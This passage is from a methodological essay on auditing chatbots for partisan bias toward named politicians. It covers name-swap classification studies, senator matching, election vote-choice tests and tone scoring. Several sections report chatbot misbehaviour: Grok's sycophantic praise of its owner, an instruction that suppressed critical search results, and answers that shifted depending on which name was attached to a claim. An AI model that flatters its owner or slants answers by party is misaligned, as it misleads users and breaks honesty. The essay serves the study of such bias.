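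These questions can reveal a rival explanation for a gap, but they can't confirm it. A model's description of a name may come from the same associations that the audit is meant to measure, which makes it a poor substitute for an independent check. *AgentFairBench* raises this problem of circularity about its own test. An association may also have no effect on the answer. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a model may link a surname to an elite university without favoring that surname in a later decision.

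### Sentences that settle the answer

A cleaner approach keeps the name's associations but makes them irrelevant to the task. The auditor writes a sentence with a blank for the name and asks the model to classify the sentence. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, give the example of a politician who "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict". That description is favorable whoever the politician is, so the invariance standard applies and the label should be "positive" for every name.

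The researchers selected 450 sentences from European news articles, 150 each with positive, neutral and negative sentiment. They excluded sentences that would stop making sense with a different name, such as one about Angela Merkel meeting Germany's Social Democrats to negotiate a coalition. They wrote a male and a female version of each selected sentence, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians, and had seven models label the sentiment toward the named person in six languages. This produced 593,550 prompts for each combination of model and language, or nearly 25 million in total.

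To measure how much the name mattered, they calculated the entropy of the labels for each sentence:

H = −Σ p(l) log p(l)

Here p(l) is the share of names for which the model chose label l. H is zero if every name gets the same label. If 90 percent of the names get "positive" and 10 percent get "neutral", H is 0.47 bits, and an even split among the three labels gives the maximum of 1.58. The average H over the 450 sentences was above zero for all 42 combinations of model and language. A low H doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct, because a model that gave every name the same wrong label would also score zero.

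Entropy also doesn't show which politicians get more positive or negative labels, so the researchers compared average sentiment by political alignment. Left-wing, center-left and centrist politicians tended to get more positive labels, and right-wing and far-right politicians more negative ones. The pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and stronger in larger models than in smaller ones from the same family. Among individuals, Donald Trump scored −0.23 and France's Marine Le Pen −0.28, while Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's former prime minister, scored +0.12. Adolf Hitler scored −0.81. A name like his can affect how a sentence is read without any party bias, since a reader may reasonably suspect that praise for Hitler is ironic.

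As a control, the study also had GPT-4 invent a name for each real politician that fitted the same sex, birth year and country. With these names, most of the differences between alignments disappeared, so the differences must have come largely from what the models associated with the real people.

Elbouanani and colleagues go further and conclude that political attributes are the main cause. Their control can't show that, because replacing a real name with an invented one removes fame, scandals and personal history along with party. A model might penalize Trump for reasons that don't apply to an obscure Republican. An auditor could test the party label more directly by using one invented name twice, as "Republican Senator Alan Whitcombe" and "Democratic Senator Alan Whitcombe". Even then, the label would introduce its own assumptions, as the word "democracy" did.

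The invented names were not neutral either. Women's names averaged +0.03 and men's −0.01, and three of the ten lowest-scoring invented politicians had the first name Vladimir, perhaps because of Vladimir Putin. Auditors who use invented names should therefore put the same names under both party labels, so that any effect of the name cancels out.

### Turning a bias score into a score for a pair

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), a much larger follow-up, tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 984 politicians as well as on countries and companies. It used three languages and four forms of prompt, and produced 1.9 billion data points, about 784 million of them on politicians. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the sentences, roughly 1,000 for each task. The four tasks for politicians were to classify the sentiment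 toward the person, the quality of leadership, the motive behind a policy and the seriousness of an ethical lapse.

Because the researchers ran the models themselves, they could record the probability of every label instead of only the label chosen. Their score starts by giving each label a weight. For sentiment, "positive" counts 3, "neutral" 2 and "negative" 1. The score of name e on sentence j is the average weight, given the model's probabilities:

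s(e, j) = Σ w(l) × P(l | e, j)

Suppose a model gives the three labels probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 when Senator A's name is in the blank. The score is 3 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.15 + 1 × 0.05 = 2.75. With Senator B's name, the probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the score is 2.60.

The next step removes the influence of the sentence. If μ(j) is the average score of all names on sentence j and σ(j) is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary, the standardized score is

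δ(e, j) = (s(e, j) − μ(j)) / σ(j)

The politician's overall bias score, Δ(e), is δ averaged over the sentences in each task and then over the tasks. A positive score means that the name leads to better labels than the average name does.

A paired audit needs the difference between two such scores. For one task it is

Δ(a) − Δ(b) = average over j of [s(a, j) − s(b, j)] / σ(j)

The average μ(j) cancels, so only the two senators' scores and σ(j) remain. In the example above, the raw gap is 0.15. If σ(j) is 0.1, the sentence adds 1.5 to the average, and if σ(j) is 0.3, it adds 0.5. The same subtraction works for the published scores. Joe Biden's is +0.37 and Trump's is −0.87, so the score for that pair is 1.24.

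The study reports its main results for politicians as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the individuals in those groups. The researchers count a d of 0.8 or more as large.

| Comparison | Average bias scores | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Left, center-left and center vs. right and far right, all tasks | 0.040 vs. −0.052 | 0.961 |
| Far right vs. everyone else, motive behind a policy | −0.131 vs. 0.017 | 0.725 |
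| Far right vs. everyone else, leadership | 0.017 vs. −0.003 | 0.329 |
| Women vs. men | 0.075 vs. −0.019 | 0.989 |

On a typical sentence, the scores of left-wing and right-wing names differ by only 0.092, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The d is much larger, at 0.961, because each politician's score averages thousands of sentences and therefore contains very little noise. The evidence that a difference exists is strong, but few users would notice it in a single answer. Trump, Ardern and Silvio Berlusconi, Italy's former prime minister, are far outside the usual range. Nearly everyone at the two ends of the list is famous, which suggests that personal reputation matters a good deal in addition to alignment.

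The far right did slightly better than other groups on leadership, so the penalty depends on the task. Sex also complicates the comparison, because women make up about 23 percent of the left and center group but only 13 percent of the right-wing group. If the gap between women and men is the same across the spectrum, this imbalance accounts for about 0.01 of the 0.092 difference between the two groups, or roughly a tenth.

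Elbouanani and colleagues checked whether their results depended on using machine-written sentences by repeating the measurement on real text, including news articles and tweets, after replacing the original names and removing identifying details. For politicians in news sentences, the correlation between the two sets of bias scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.98 across seven models and three languages. This is good evidence that artificial and real sentences produce similar rankings of politicians. It doesn't show that the gaps between politicians' scores are the right size, because doubling every gap in the artificial results would leave the correlation unchanged. It is also weaker evidence about politicians in the middle of the ranking, since a few extreme scores can produce a high correlation by themselves.

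Dividing by the standard deviation is also a problem because it can make a small difference look large. Suppose a simpler task has two labels, and the score is the probability of "positive". If the average name scores 0.91 on a sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.005, a senator who scores 0.90 gets a standardized score of (0.90 − 0.91) / 0.005 = −2. The probability has fallen by only one percentage point, and the model would choose "positive" either way. On another sentence with the same average but a standard deviation of 0.2, a score of −2 would mean that the probability had fallen to 0.51. Both sentences count equally when the standardized scores are averaged.

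This distortion is greatest when the design works best, with the sentence almost completely determining the label. All names then get nearly the same score, so σ(j) is tiny and trivial shifts look enormous. An auditor should therefore report the raw difference in probability alongside the standardized one, as well as how often the chosen label changes. The label count alone would miss a drop in probability from 0.90 to 0.55, which leaves the label unchanged.

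### When the text is fixed but the answer is open

The method depends on sentences that settle the label, but the models' accuracy suggests that many do not. In the 2026 study, the best average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) on the politician tasks was 0.774. Some of the errors surely came from weak models, but some of the labels are debatable. One sentence describes a politician with undisclosed business ties to companies affected by a policy. The intended label is "conflict of interest", and "requires investigation" counts as a different, worse label, though many readers would say both apply. When a sentence leaves room for judgment, a model that uses outside information about the politician is not clearly making a mistake.

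An audit can also hold the text fixed but ask a question whose answer reasonably depends on who wrote it. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) had language models play Spanish voters and judge the same social media posts attributed to different party leaders. Attributing a post to a rival leader lowered the simulated voters' support for it, and the name of Santiago Abascal, who leads the right-wing party Vox, lowered it the most. This may be accurate role-play, since human readers also respond to who is speaking and can have good reasons to, such as trusting a promise more when the speaker is likely to keep it. Any name lowered support compared with an anonymous post, so an auditor can't treat the anonymous version as a neutral baseline and count every departure from it as bias against the person named.

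In the most extreme case, the text contains no useful information. In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) told a model from the French company Mistral that one of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a top manager and the other an assistant, and asked it to guess which was which. The prompt included the clue that "Philippe likes birdwatching and Elena does not like travelling", the same clue with the names swapped, or no clue. The researchers collected 300 answers, varying the wording, the order of the names and the level of randomness.

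Vladimirova and colleagues print two answers in which the model made the birdwatcher the manager, once when that was Philippe and once when it was Elena. The verdict followed the trait, as one would expect from a model that ignored the names, but Vladimirova and colleagues say that it followed the names and present it as an example of unequal treatment. Two further transcripts are better evidence of a problem. Given the same prompts again, the model gave the job to the person who disliked travel. It also changed its reasons, describing birdwatching as a local hobby in one answer and as one that often requires travel in another.

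With Elena as the birdwatcher and little randomness, the model made Elena the manager in 50 percent of answers and Philippe in 26 percent, and most of the rest were ambiguous. With more randomness, the figures were 26 and 28 percent. An auditor who saw only the less random answers might report a clear bias toward Elena. The researchers also ran the clue with the names swapped, and averaging the two versions cancels out the effect of the hobby. On average, the model made Elena the manager in 40 percent of the less random answers and Philippe in 34 percent. In the more random answers, Philippe led by 31 percent to 24. With 100 answers in each setting, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

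An audit of senators can use the same safeguard. If a template mentions two politicians, or attaches different details to each, the auditor should also run it with the names swapped. This keeps the effects of the prompt's details from being mistaken for an effect of the name, though it doesn't make an open question less open.

### From labels to chat answers

Almost all of this evidence comes from models choosing a label, which people rarely ask chatbots to do. Elbouanani and colleagues warn against applying their results to open-ended writing. A small drop in the probability of "positive" might disappear when a model writes a speech, because the user's request already sets the tone. It might also grow, since a long answer involves hundreds of choices that could all lean slightly the same way. A classification test also can't detect when a model refuses to write something.

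The choice of models adds to the uncertainty. The 2026 study left out closed models such as GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and its newest model dates from April 2025. The 2025 study included one commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, which also favored left-libertarian politicians, but that model is small and now old. The trends are not much help in extrapolating to today's chatbots, which are both large and heavily trained to follow instructions, because larger models showed more bias while instruction training reduced it slightly. Consumer products also come with standing instructions and web search, which the researchers did not test.

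Auditors can narrow this gap by using fixed texts in tasks that people actually give to chatbots. In the senator audit, some of the 20 templates could ask the chatbot to correct the spelling in a supplied press release, or to summarize a supplied 500-word statement in three sentences. The chatbot would answer in ordinary prose, but the supplied text would determine most of what belongs in the answer. A summary would be faulty if it added a criticism that isn't in the senator's statement. Requests for speeches, jokes and ratings are different because a good answer has to draw on the senator's record, so for those templates the auditor has to find senators whose records are similar enough to compare.

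## Which politicians are comparable

No two senators differ only in party, so the auditor has to decide which other traits matter, how to measure them and how large a difference to tolerate.

### Eight traits to match

Office matters because it limits what a politician can have done. Governors sign laws and manage disasters, while senators vote, draft bills and question officials. A chatbot asked to list their achievements will therefore give different kinds of answers, regardless of party. Everyone in the senator audit holds the same office, but some also hold powerful posts within the Senate. Committee chairs normally come from the majority party, so a Republican chair has no Democratic chair to pair with. The closest equivalent is the ranking member, who leads the minority party's side of the committee.

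The auditor can measure seniority as the number of years since a senator took the seat. Someone with 24 years in the Senate has cast thousands more votes than someone with four, which gives a chatbot more to praise and criticize. The auditor needs to count years in earlier offices separately, because a first-term senator who spent 20 years in the House also has a long record.

Sitting senators are all incumbents, but incumbency can skew an audit that includes challengers. In *How AI Candidate Comparisons Hurt Democratic Challengers*, Labandibar (2026) describes asking ChatGPT about the race in Ohio's 7th congressional district. ChatGPT offered a "neutral side-by-side comparison" that included voting records. It listed the incumbent's committee posts and legislative accomplishments, then noted that the challenger had no such record. This is only one race, and Labandibar volunteers to make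 candidates more visible to chatbots, but a comparison of voting records clearly favors the only candidate who has one. If one party has more incumbents in the sample, this advantage will look like party bias. Sitting senators do differ in whether they were on the ballot in November 2026, which matters because a campaign produces attack ads and fact-checks that a chatbot with web search can find.

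The auditor can measure prominence by counting visits to each senator's Wikipedia page in the year before the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Fame is very uneven, so ratios are more useful than differences. An extra 300,000 visits would quadruple the count for a senator who had 100,000 but add only 10% for one who had 3 million. Without this criterion, the audit may compare a senator who is well covered in the training text with one who is covered so little that the model's answers are guesswork.

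The training cutoff also affects how much of a senator's career the model can know about. The auditor can calculate the share as

share = (training cutoff − first day in the Senate) / (date of audit − first day in the Senate)

If the model's training cutoff was a year before the audit, its training data can cover only two of a senator's three years in office (67%), compared with seven of eight (88%) for a longer-serving senator. The model might describe the newer senator mainly by an earlier job, or miss the bill that made the senator known. Web search reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the model may not search.

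Two politicians who match well can also stop matching as events change what models associate with each of them. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* reports on a study in which researchers repeatedly asked models during the 2024 campaign which candidate various adjectives described. "Charismatic" and "compassionate" moved mostly to Harris, while "competent" and "trustworthy" shifted toward Trump. The researchers say they can't attribute these shifts to Harris's nomination alone. Auditors should measure the traits close to the date of the test.

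The best sources for a senator's legal record are court files and the findings of the Senate ethics committee, and the record should include the current status of each case. Auditors should pair a senator who has a conviction only with another who has one, or leave that senator out. Otherwise the conviction will cause warranted differences in the biographies, jokes and perhaps even speeches of praise that the chatbot writes.

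Demographic traits include age, sex and race. The auditor needs to match on sex because women received better scores than men in the large classification study described earlier, and they make up a larger share of Democratic senators than of Republican ones. Matching exactly on race is harder because few senators are not white. The auditor can leave race unmatched and check whether the result changes after excluding pairs of senators of different races.

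Shared first names can also affect a comparison. When Elbouanani and colleagues mapped politicians by how similarly models scored them, they found no consistent separation by ideology. Politicians who shared a first name were often closer together than politicians from the same party. The Senate has several Johns, and two of them might show an unusually small gap just because they share a name. John Kennedy of Louisiana also shares his full name with a president, so every prompt should include the senator's title and state.

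Controversy is the hardest trait to measure. One option is the share of national news articles about a senator that mainly concern a dispute over the senator's conduct. That share depends on what newspapers choose to cover, so some auditors might not want to match senators on controversy at all.

### How partial matching can make an audit worse

Matching on some of these traits is not always better than matching on none, as Heckman (1998) showed in *Detecting Discrimination*.

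Suppose a chatbot writes a profile of each senator, and the number of critical remarks equals the senator's prominence plus controversy, each scored from 0 to 10. The chatbot uses this rule regardless of party. Party A's senators average 6 for prominence and 4 for controversy, while Party B's average 4 and 6. The two traits are independent within each party.

If the auditor pairs senators at random, profiles from both parties average 10 critical remarks:

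Party A: 6 + 4 = 10  
Party B: 4 + 6 = 10

Now suppose the auditor pairs only senators who have the same prominence, say 5. Their controversy scores still average 4 and 6:

Party A: 5 + 4 = 9  
Party B: 5 + 6 = 11

The chatbot doesn't use party at all, but in the matched audit it makes two more critical remarks about Party B's senators. In the random pairs, the difference in prominence canceled out the difference in controversy. Matching removed only the difference in prominence, so the difference in controversy now affects the result.

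Neumark makes the same point with the equation for a matched pair of job applicants. Random pairs give the discrimination term γ plus the average differences in both traits. Pairs matched on one trait give γ plus the average difference in the other. If the two differences cancel out, random pairs give the correct γ but matched pairs do not.

Matching on one trait helps when the same party is higher on both. If Party A averaged 6 on both traits and Party B averaged 4, random pairs would differ by four remarks, and pairs matched on prominence would differ by only two.

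In the real Senate, prominence and controversy probably aren't independent, since a scandal can make an obscure senator famous. If controversy rises by b points with each extra point of prominence within a party, then

matched gap = difference in controversy − b × difference in prominence

The table applies this to both examples. Each entry is Party A's average number of critical remarks minus Party B's.

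| Average prominence and controversy | Random pairs | Matched on prominence, b = 0 | Matched on prominence, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 6 and 4; B: 4 and 6 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| A: 6 and 6; B: 4 and 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The correlation makes the first case worse. A Party A senator with a prominence of 5 is less famous than average for that party and therefore less controversial, at 3.5. A Party B senator with the same prominence is more famous than average for that party and therefore more controversial, at 6.5. In the second case, the correlation narrows the gap. Neumark warns about negative correlations, which would widen it. If b were below −1, matching would do more harm than good even when one party was higher on both traits.

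An auditor seldom knows which of these cases applies. According to Heckman, nobody had shown that matching on a subset of traits removes the bias, or even that it works better than comparing random pairs. This is easier to check with chatbots than with the employers Heckman discussed, because auditors can run some random cross-party pairs alongside the matched ones and compare the gaps. If matching creates or reverses a gap, an unmatched trait may be responsible. But matching might instead have exposed real bias that another difference was hiding, so the auditor still has to look for the trait.

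The hiring audits that Heckman reviewed also show why a few pairs are not enough. In Denver, employers gave a job to only the white tester in 5 of one pair's 18 audits, and to only the Black tester in none. With another pair, they gave a job to only the Black tester in 10 of 53 audits, and to only the white tester in none. The pairs may have met different employers, but differences between the testers are also a plausible explanation. An audit of two famous senators would have the same weakness, and repeating the prompts would not fix it.

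### Building the 45 pairs

The Senate is almost too small for the hypothetical audit, which has 30 cross-party pairs and 15 same-party pairs. If no senator could appear twice, the audit would need 90 of the 100 senators. It is better to choose 60 senators for the cross-party pairs and use 30 of them again in the same-party pairs. The auditor should collect new answers each time a senator appears, so that one unusual batch doesn't affect two pairs. Pairs that share a senator are still not fully independent, and the analysis has to allow for that.

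Before matching, the auditor removes people with no good counterpart. These include the two party leaders and anyone who has been a nominee for president or vice president. Bernie Sanders and Angus King are independents who sit with the Democrats, so they also make poor representatives of a party. The auditor then lists every possible pair of a Democrat and a Republican who agree on sex, legal record and whether they were on the ballot in November 2026, and calculates a distance for each pair:

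distance = (difference in years served) / 6 + log₂(ratio of page visits) + (difference in share before cutoff) / 0.15 + (difference in age) / 10

The visit ratio divides the larger number of visits by the smaller, and the other differences are absolute values. Each term reaches 1 at the largest difference the auditor will accept, which is six years of service, twice as many visits, 0.15 in the share of the career before the cutoff, or ten years of age. The auditor rejects a pair if any term exceeds 1, even if the others are zero. These limits are a matter of judgment, so the auditor should publish them before collecting any answers.

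Suppose one senator has served 14 years, is 66 and had 600,000 page visits, and another has served 10 years, is 61 and had 900,000. With a training cutoff a year before the audit, the distance is 0.67 + 0.58 + 0.19 + 0.50 = 1.94, and the pair passes. If the second senator had 1.5 million visits, the prominence term would be 1.32 and the auditor would reject the pair. The senators from the earlier example, with three and eight years in office, are close enough in seniority but also fail because their shares before the cutoff differ by 0.21.

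Repeatedly matching the closest remaining pair can produce bad matches at the end. Suppose Democrat 1 is 0.2 from Republican 1 and 0.4 from Republican 2, while Democrat 2 is 0.5 from Republican 1 and 2.5 from Republican 2. Matching Democrat 1 with Republican 1 leaves Democrat 2 with Republican 2, for a total distance of 2.7. Swapping the Republicans reduces the total to 0.9. Matching software can find the set of 30 pairs with the smallest total distance. If only 26 pairs pass the rule, the auditor should run the audit with 26 rather than relax the limits.

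For the same-party pairs, the auditor chooses seven pairs of Democrats and eight of Republicans under the same rule. These pairs are a fair benchmark only if their members differ as much as the members of the cross-party pairs do. If they are more alike, the gaps in how the chatbot treats them will be too small, and ordinary differences between senators in the cross-party pairs will look partisan. An auditor could easily make this mistake, because thirty senators from one party can form 435 different pairs, enough to find 15 that match almost perfectly. Pairing two senators from the same state and party can cause the same problem, because they share voters and local issues, which most cross-party pairs do not.

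A balance table shows whether the matching worked. The figures here are invented, like the rest of the audit.

| Trait | 30 Democrats | 30 Republicans | Average difference within cross-party pairs | Average difference within same-party pairs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in the Senate | 11.4 | 10.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Page visits (median) | 430,000 | 460,000 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
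| Share of career before cutoff | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Age | 63 | 62 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 10 |
| Women | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | Must match |
| On the ballot in November 2026 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | Must match |
| Convictions, charges or ethics findings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Must match |
| News articles about controversies | 6% | 9% | 5 points | 4 points | No limit |

The party averages alone don't show whether the politicians in each pair are comparable. If one pair has a Democrat with 20 years in office and a Republican with two, and another pair has the reverse, both parties average 11 years even though neither pair is a good match. The columns for differences within pairs would show the mismatch.

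Matching also excludes many of the most famous senators, who often have no counterpart within a factor of two. The results therefore apply mainly to moderately famous senators, though users are more likely to ask about the most famous ones. The auditor can test those too, but should report their pairs separately.

### Should auditors match on controversy?

In the balance table, 9 percent of articles about the Republicans concern controversies, compared with 6 percent for the Democrats. The auditor could remove most of this difference by adding a limit on either controversy or press tone (how favorable a senator's overall coverage is) to the matching rule.

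The argument for taking controversies into account is that they are often about things senators really did. If one senator shoved a reporter and the other did nothing similar, a profile that mentions the shove is accurate. Such differences may not cancel out over 30 pairs, because one party may have had more misconduct in the years covered by the model's training data. An audit that ignored them would count warranted differences as bias.

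The argument against matching on press coverage is that it can hide the bias the auditor is looking for. A model learns about senators partly from news articles, so if newspapers treat one party more harshly, the model may do the same. A senator's party would then affect the chatbot's answers through the coverage. Suppose one senator filed a financial disclosure late and a senator from the other party hid gifts from a lobbyist, but the press was equally hostile to both. An auditor who matched on press tone could pair them. If the chatbot criticized both equally, the audit would find no gap, even though the chatbot had treated a late filing as harshly as hidden gifts.

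Matching senators on press tone tests whether the chatbot treats the parties differently beyond what its sources would explain. Leaving tone unmatched tests whether users get different answers about the two parties' senators, including any difference that comes from the sources. A developer looking for a fault in training may care more about the first test, and a voter about the second.

Auditors can reduce the disagreement by matching senators on their conduct rather than on how the press covered it. Court files, ethics findings, attendance records and transcripts show what senators did without relying on a reporter's tone. For conduct that leaves no official record, such as an insult at a rally, raters from both parties could judge a description with the names and parties removed. Prosecutors and ethics committees may be biased too, and someone has to decide which incidents the raters see,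 but this is still a better basis for matching than press tone.

The auditor should then report the gap both with and without matching on controversy, so that readers can see how much this choice changes the result. Suppose Republicans' profiles score 0.30 points lower for warmth without this matching and 0.10 points lower with it. Most of the gap is then associated with controversy, but the auditor can't tell from these scores whether the senators' conduct or the coverage of it was responsible. Matching on controversy will probably also reject more pairs, so part of the change could come from testing different senators. The auditor should list the senators in each version so that readers can check this.

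### Opposing candidates as natural pairs

Elections provide ready-made pairs. Two candidates in the same race seek the same office from the same voters, and users have a practical reason to compare them. These pairs are not always fair, since one candidate is often an incumbent and the other may be almost unknown. But an auditor with hundreds of races can compare those with a Democratic incumbent, a Republican incumbent and no incumbent. Primaries also provide same-party pairs, as do some general elections in California and Washington, where the top two primary finishers advance regardless of party.

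The research team Convovo used this approach on October 21, 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections. In *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI have party leanings too?"), the Taiwanese journalist 林承志 (2026) describes the method and recalculates the results from Convovo's published data. The team asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. In its prompt, the team named the race but not the candidates, and told the models to choose one person and not to hedge or merely describe both sides. Both models could search the web, and each answered three times per race, giving 1,437 answers per model.

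| Answers | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other candidates and remaining answers | 13 | 24 |

When GPT picked a major-party candidate, it picked the Democrat 97 percent of the time, while Grok picked the Republican 92 percent of the time. These percentages exclude refusals, which made up 22 percent of GPT's answers and 26 percent of Grok's. Even if each model had refused only in races where it would otherwise have chosen the other party, GPT would still have chosen Democrats 75 percent of the time and Grok would have chosen Republicans 66 percent of the time.

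The candidates' qualifications can't easily explain this pattern. Both models chose candidates in the same races, so a shared preference for incumbents or experienced candidates would have led to similar choices, but they nearly always chose opposite parties. Comparing the two models provides stronger evidence than either percentage alone, since a single model's choices might reflect something about that year's candidates.

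The models may have chosen mostly Democrats for reasons other than the party label. A model that picked whichever candidate supported abortion rights, for example, would also choose mostly Democrats. The prompt gave no information about the voter's priorities, so the models had to supply their own. The test measured only which candidate a model would choose when pushed, because it did not use separate requests about each person with the names swapped.

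The results were sensitive to the set-up. In a follow-up test, Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties. According to 林承志, Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. Because Convovo made both changes at once, it is unclear whether the missing search results or the added names caused the refusals. Each request to Grok also included about 1,240 extra tokens, or fragments of text, that Convovo could not read or remove. They may have contained instructions that affected the choices. Convovo ran these tests through the API, the interface for developers, which OpenAI says does not represent the experience of using ChatGPT.

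### People without a peer

There is only one sitting US president, and former presidents are imperfect comparisons. A model's training data includes historians' judgments of their whole time in office, while much of its data on the current president is daily news. If a chatbot is colder toward Donald Trump than toward Joe Biden, the auditor should also compare Trump with George W. Bush, another Republican. A similar gap there would suggest that party is not the main reason. Using fixed texts also helps, as does comparing similar actions by several administrations instead of the presidents themselves. Even so, the result describes how a chatbot treats one person, and the auditor should not present it as evidence about a whole party.

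A chatbot company's owner presents another problem, because the company has a reason to want favorable answers about the owner and the means to produce them. In February 2025, users found that an instruction to xAI's chatbot, Grok, blocked search results saying that Trump and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed a former OpenAI employee. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that the company removed the instruction once people pointed it out.

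In November 2025, Grok began praising Musk extravagantly. Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* collected answers in which Grok ranked Musk above the basketball star LeBron James for "holistic fitness" and suggested that he was more intelligent than Albert Einstein. When asked to name the greatest person in modern history, Grok chose Musk. Grok also said it would have picked Musk over the quarterback Peyton Manning in the 1998 NFL draft, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok ranks him as world history’s greatest human*.

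Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning prompts designed to trick a model. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* points out that many of the questions were straightforward and that the praise began around the time of an update to Grok. xAI did not explain why the posts were disappearing. The posts show that Grok responded this way repeatedly, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people are more likely to share ridiculous answers than ordinary ones. The Independent says that Grok also told Washington Post journalists that Musk was the world's top human.

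Comparing Musk with LeBron James doesn't show whether Grok favors its owner or just rich and famous executives. A better test would ask the same question about James and Jeff Bezos. One user tried a similar swap of names with a historical claim, according to screenshots described by Gizmodo. Grok agreed that population decline caused the fall of Rome when the user attributed this view to Musk, but rejected it when the user attributed it to Bill Gates. The answer should have been the same, since the claim's truth doesn't depend on who believes it. However, the screenshots cover only two names and don't rule out chance.

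A model might favor its owner even without being instructed to. In July 2025, Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions, although the programmer Simon Willison found no instruction to do so. His best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, so it searched for Musk's views when a user asked for its opinion. Changing "who do you support" to "who should one support" could produce a very different result, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

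An auditor can deal with the lack of a peer by comparing chatbots as well as people. Suppose Grok rates Musk 9 out of 10 and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 6, while ChatGPT rates both 7. The difference between the two gaps is

(9 − 6) − (7 − 7) = 3

Musk and Altman have very different records, but Grok and ChatGPT are rating the same two people, so any difference between the men that both chatbots treat the same way cancels out. The remaining three points could come from Grok favoring Musk, ChatGPT favoring Altman, or both. Ratings from other companies' chatbots would help separate these possibilities. If several of them also rated Musk and Altman about equally, Grok would be the more likely source of the gap.

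## Scoring the two answers

When a chatbot rates Musk 9 out of 10, its answer is already a number. But most templates in the senator audit ask for prose, so the auditor has to choose what to measure. Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two answers.

### What to measure

Length is the easiest measure to count. It is relevant to the equal-service standard because a user who gets 400 words about one senator and 150 about another may have had less help with the second. But a longer career warrants a longer answer, so a better measure is coverage, the share of the main points about a politician that the answer includes. Suppose the auditor lists 16 main points about a veteran senator and 8 about a newcomer, and the chatbot mentions 12 of the veteran's and 6 of the newcomer's. The answer about the veteran is probably about twice as long, but both answers have 75 percent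 coverage.

Equal service also covers caveats that the user didn't request. Software that looks for words like "however" and "although" will miscount them, because those words also appear in praise, as in "Although experts said the bill could never pass, Senator ____ got it through." Some real caveats are useful. If a user wants a speech thanking a senator for a law that a court has struck down, the chatbot should mention the ruling.

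Factual accuracy can be used to test equal service when the chatbot writes about a senator's record, and invariance when the right answer is the same for everyone. It doesn't detect selective reporting, because a biography of one senator that lists only achievements and a biography of another that lists only failures can both be completely accurate.

An auditor can test whether a chatbot applies equal rules by checking whether each answer includes criticism, because the auditor can write down the rule for including it, for example "mention any formal finding of misconduct". Counting criticisms is not enough. If one biography mentions missed votes and the other repeats an anonymous accusation of bribery, each contains one criticism, but the second treats its subject much more harshly.

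Some outcomes also vary much more than others when nothing important has changed. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) swapped countries instead of politicians. They wrote 61 hypothetical scenarios in which one country violates international law against another, then reversed the roles. A judge model compared 5,600 pairs of answers from seven models and scored the differences from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions: loaded wording, the seriousness of the harm, depth of argument, legal standards and responsibility. As a baseline, the researchers kept the countries the same and reworded only the prompt's opening line.

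In depth of argument, rewording alone produced an average difference of 0.94, and swapping the countries produced 1.10. An auditor who scored only depth would have found large differences that were mostly unrelated to the countries. For loaded wording, the figures were 0.30 and 0.62, so the swap roughly doubled the difference. This suggests that loaded wording is a more sensitive measure than depth, at least for legal analysis.

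### Why tone is hard to interpret

Tone is how favorable an answer sounds. Under the equal-service standard, tone is a suitable measure for requests that specify it, such as a request for a speech of praise. For biographies, only the equal-rules standard makes sense, because an accurate account of a scandal sounds negative.

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report for the conservative think tank the Manhattan Institute, is one of the largest studies of tone toward real people. It covered 290 public figures, including US presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, as well as leaders of other Western countries. Each of 20 conversational models answered 15 neutral prompts per figure, such as "Tell me the most important facts to know about ____", for a total of 87,000 answers. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini labeled each answer negative (−1),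 neutral (0) or positive (+1) toward the person, and Rozado averaged the labels by political side. The models tended to write more positively about left-of-center figures, and their tone varied more for right-of-center figures.

Rozado did not match the political figures or adjust for whether the negative statements were true and relevant. Donald Trump's two impeachments are among the most important facts about him, and a chatbot that reported them neutrally could still get a −1. With 290 people, a single scandal has little effect on the average, but the two groups may differ in office, fame or conduct.

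One of Rozado's comparisons counts against the idea that the public record alone explains the gap. If it did, base models, which have learned from text but have not yet been trained as chatbots, should show the gap about as strongly as chatbots do. They showed a much milder one about the same people. However, Rozado warns that base models often write incoherently, which could hide a gap in their answers.

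An auditor can separate facts from slant by scoring each sentence and comparing the result with a written rule. Let

tone = (favorable sentences − unfavorable sentences) / all sentences

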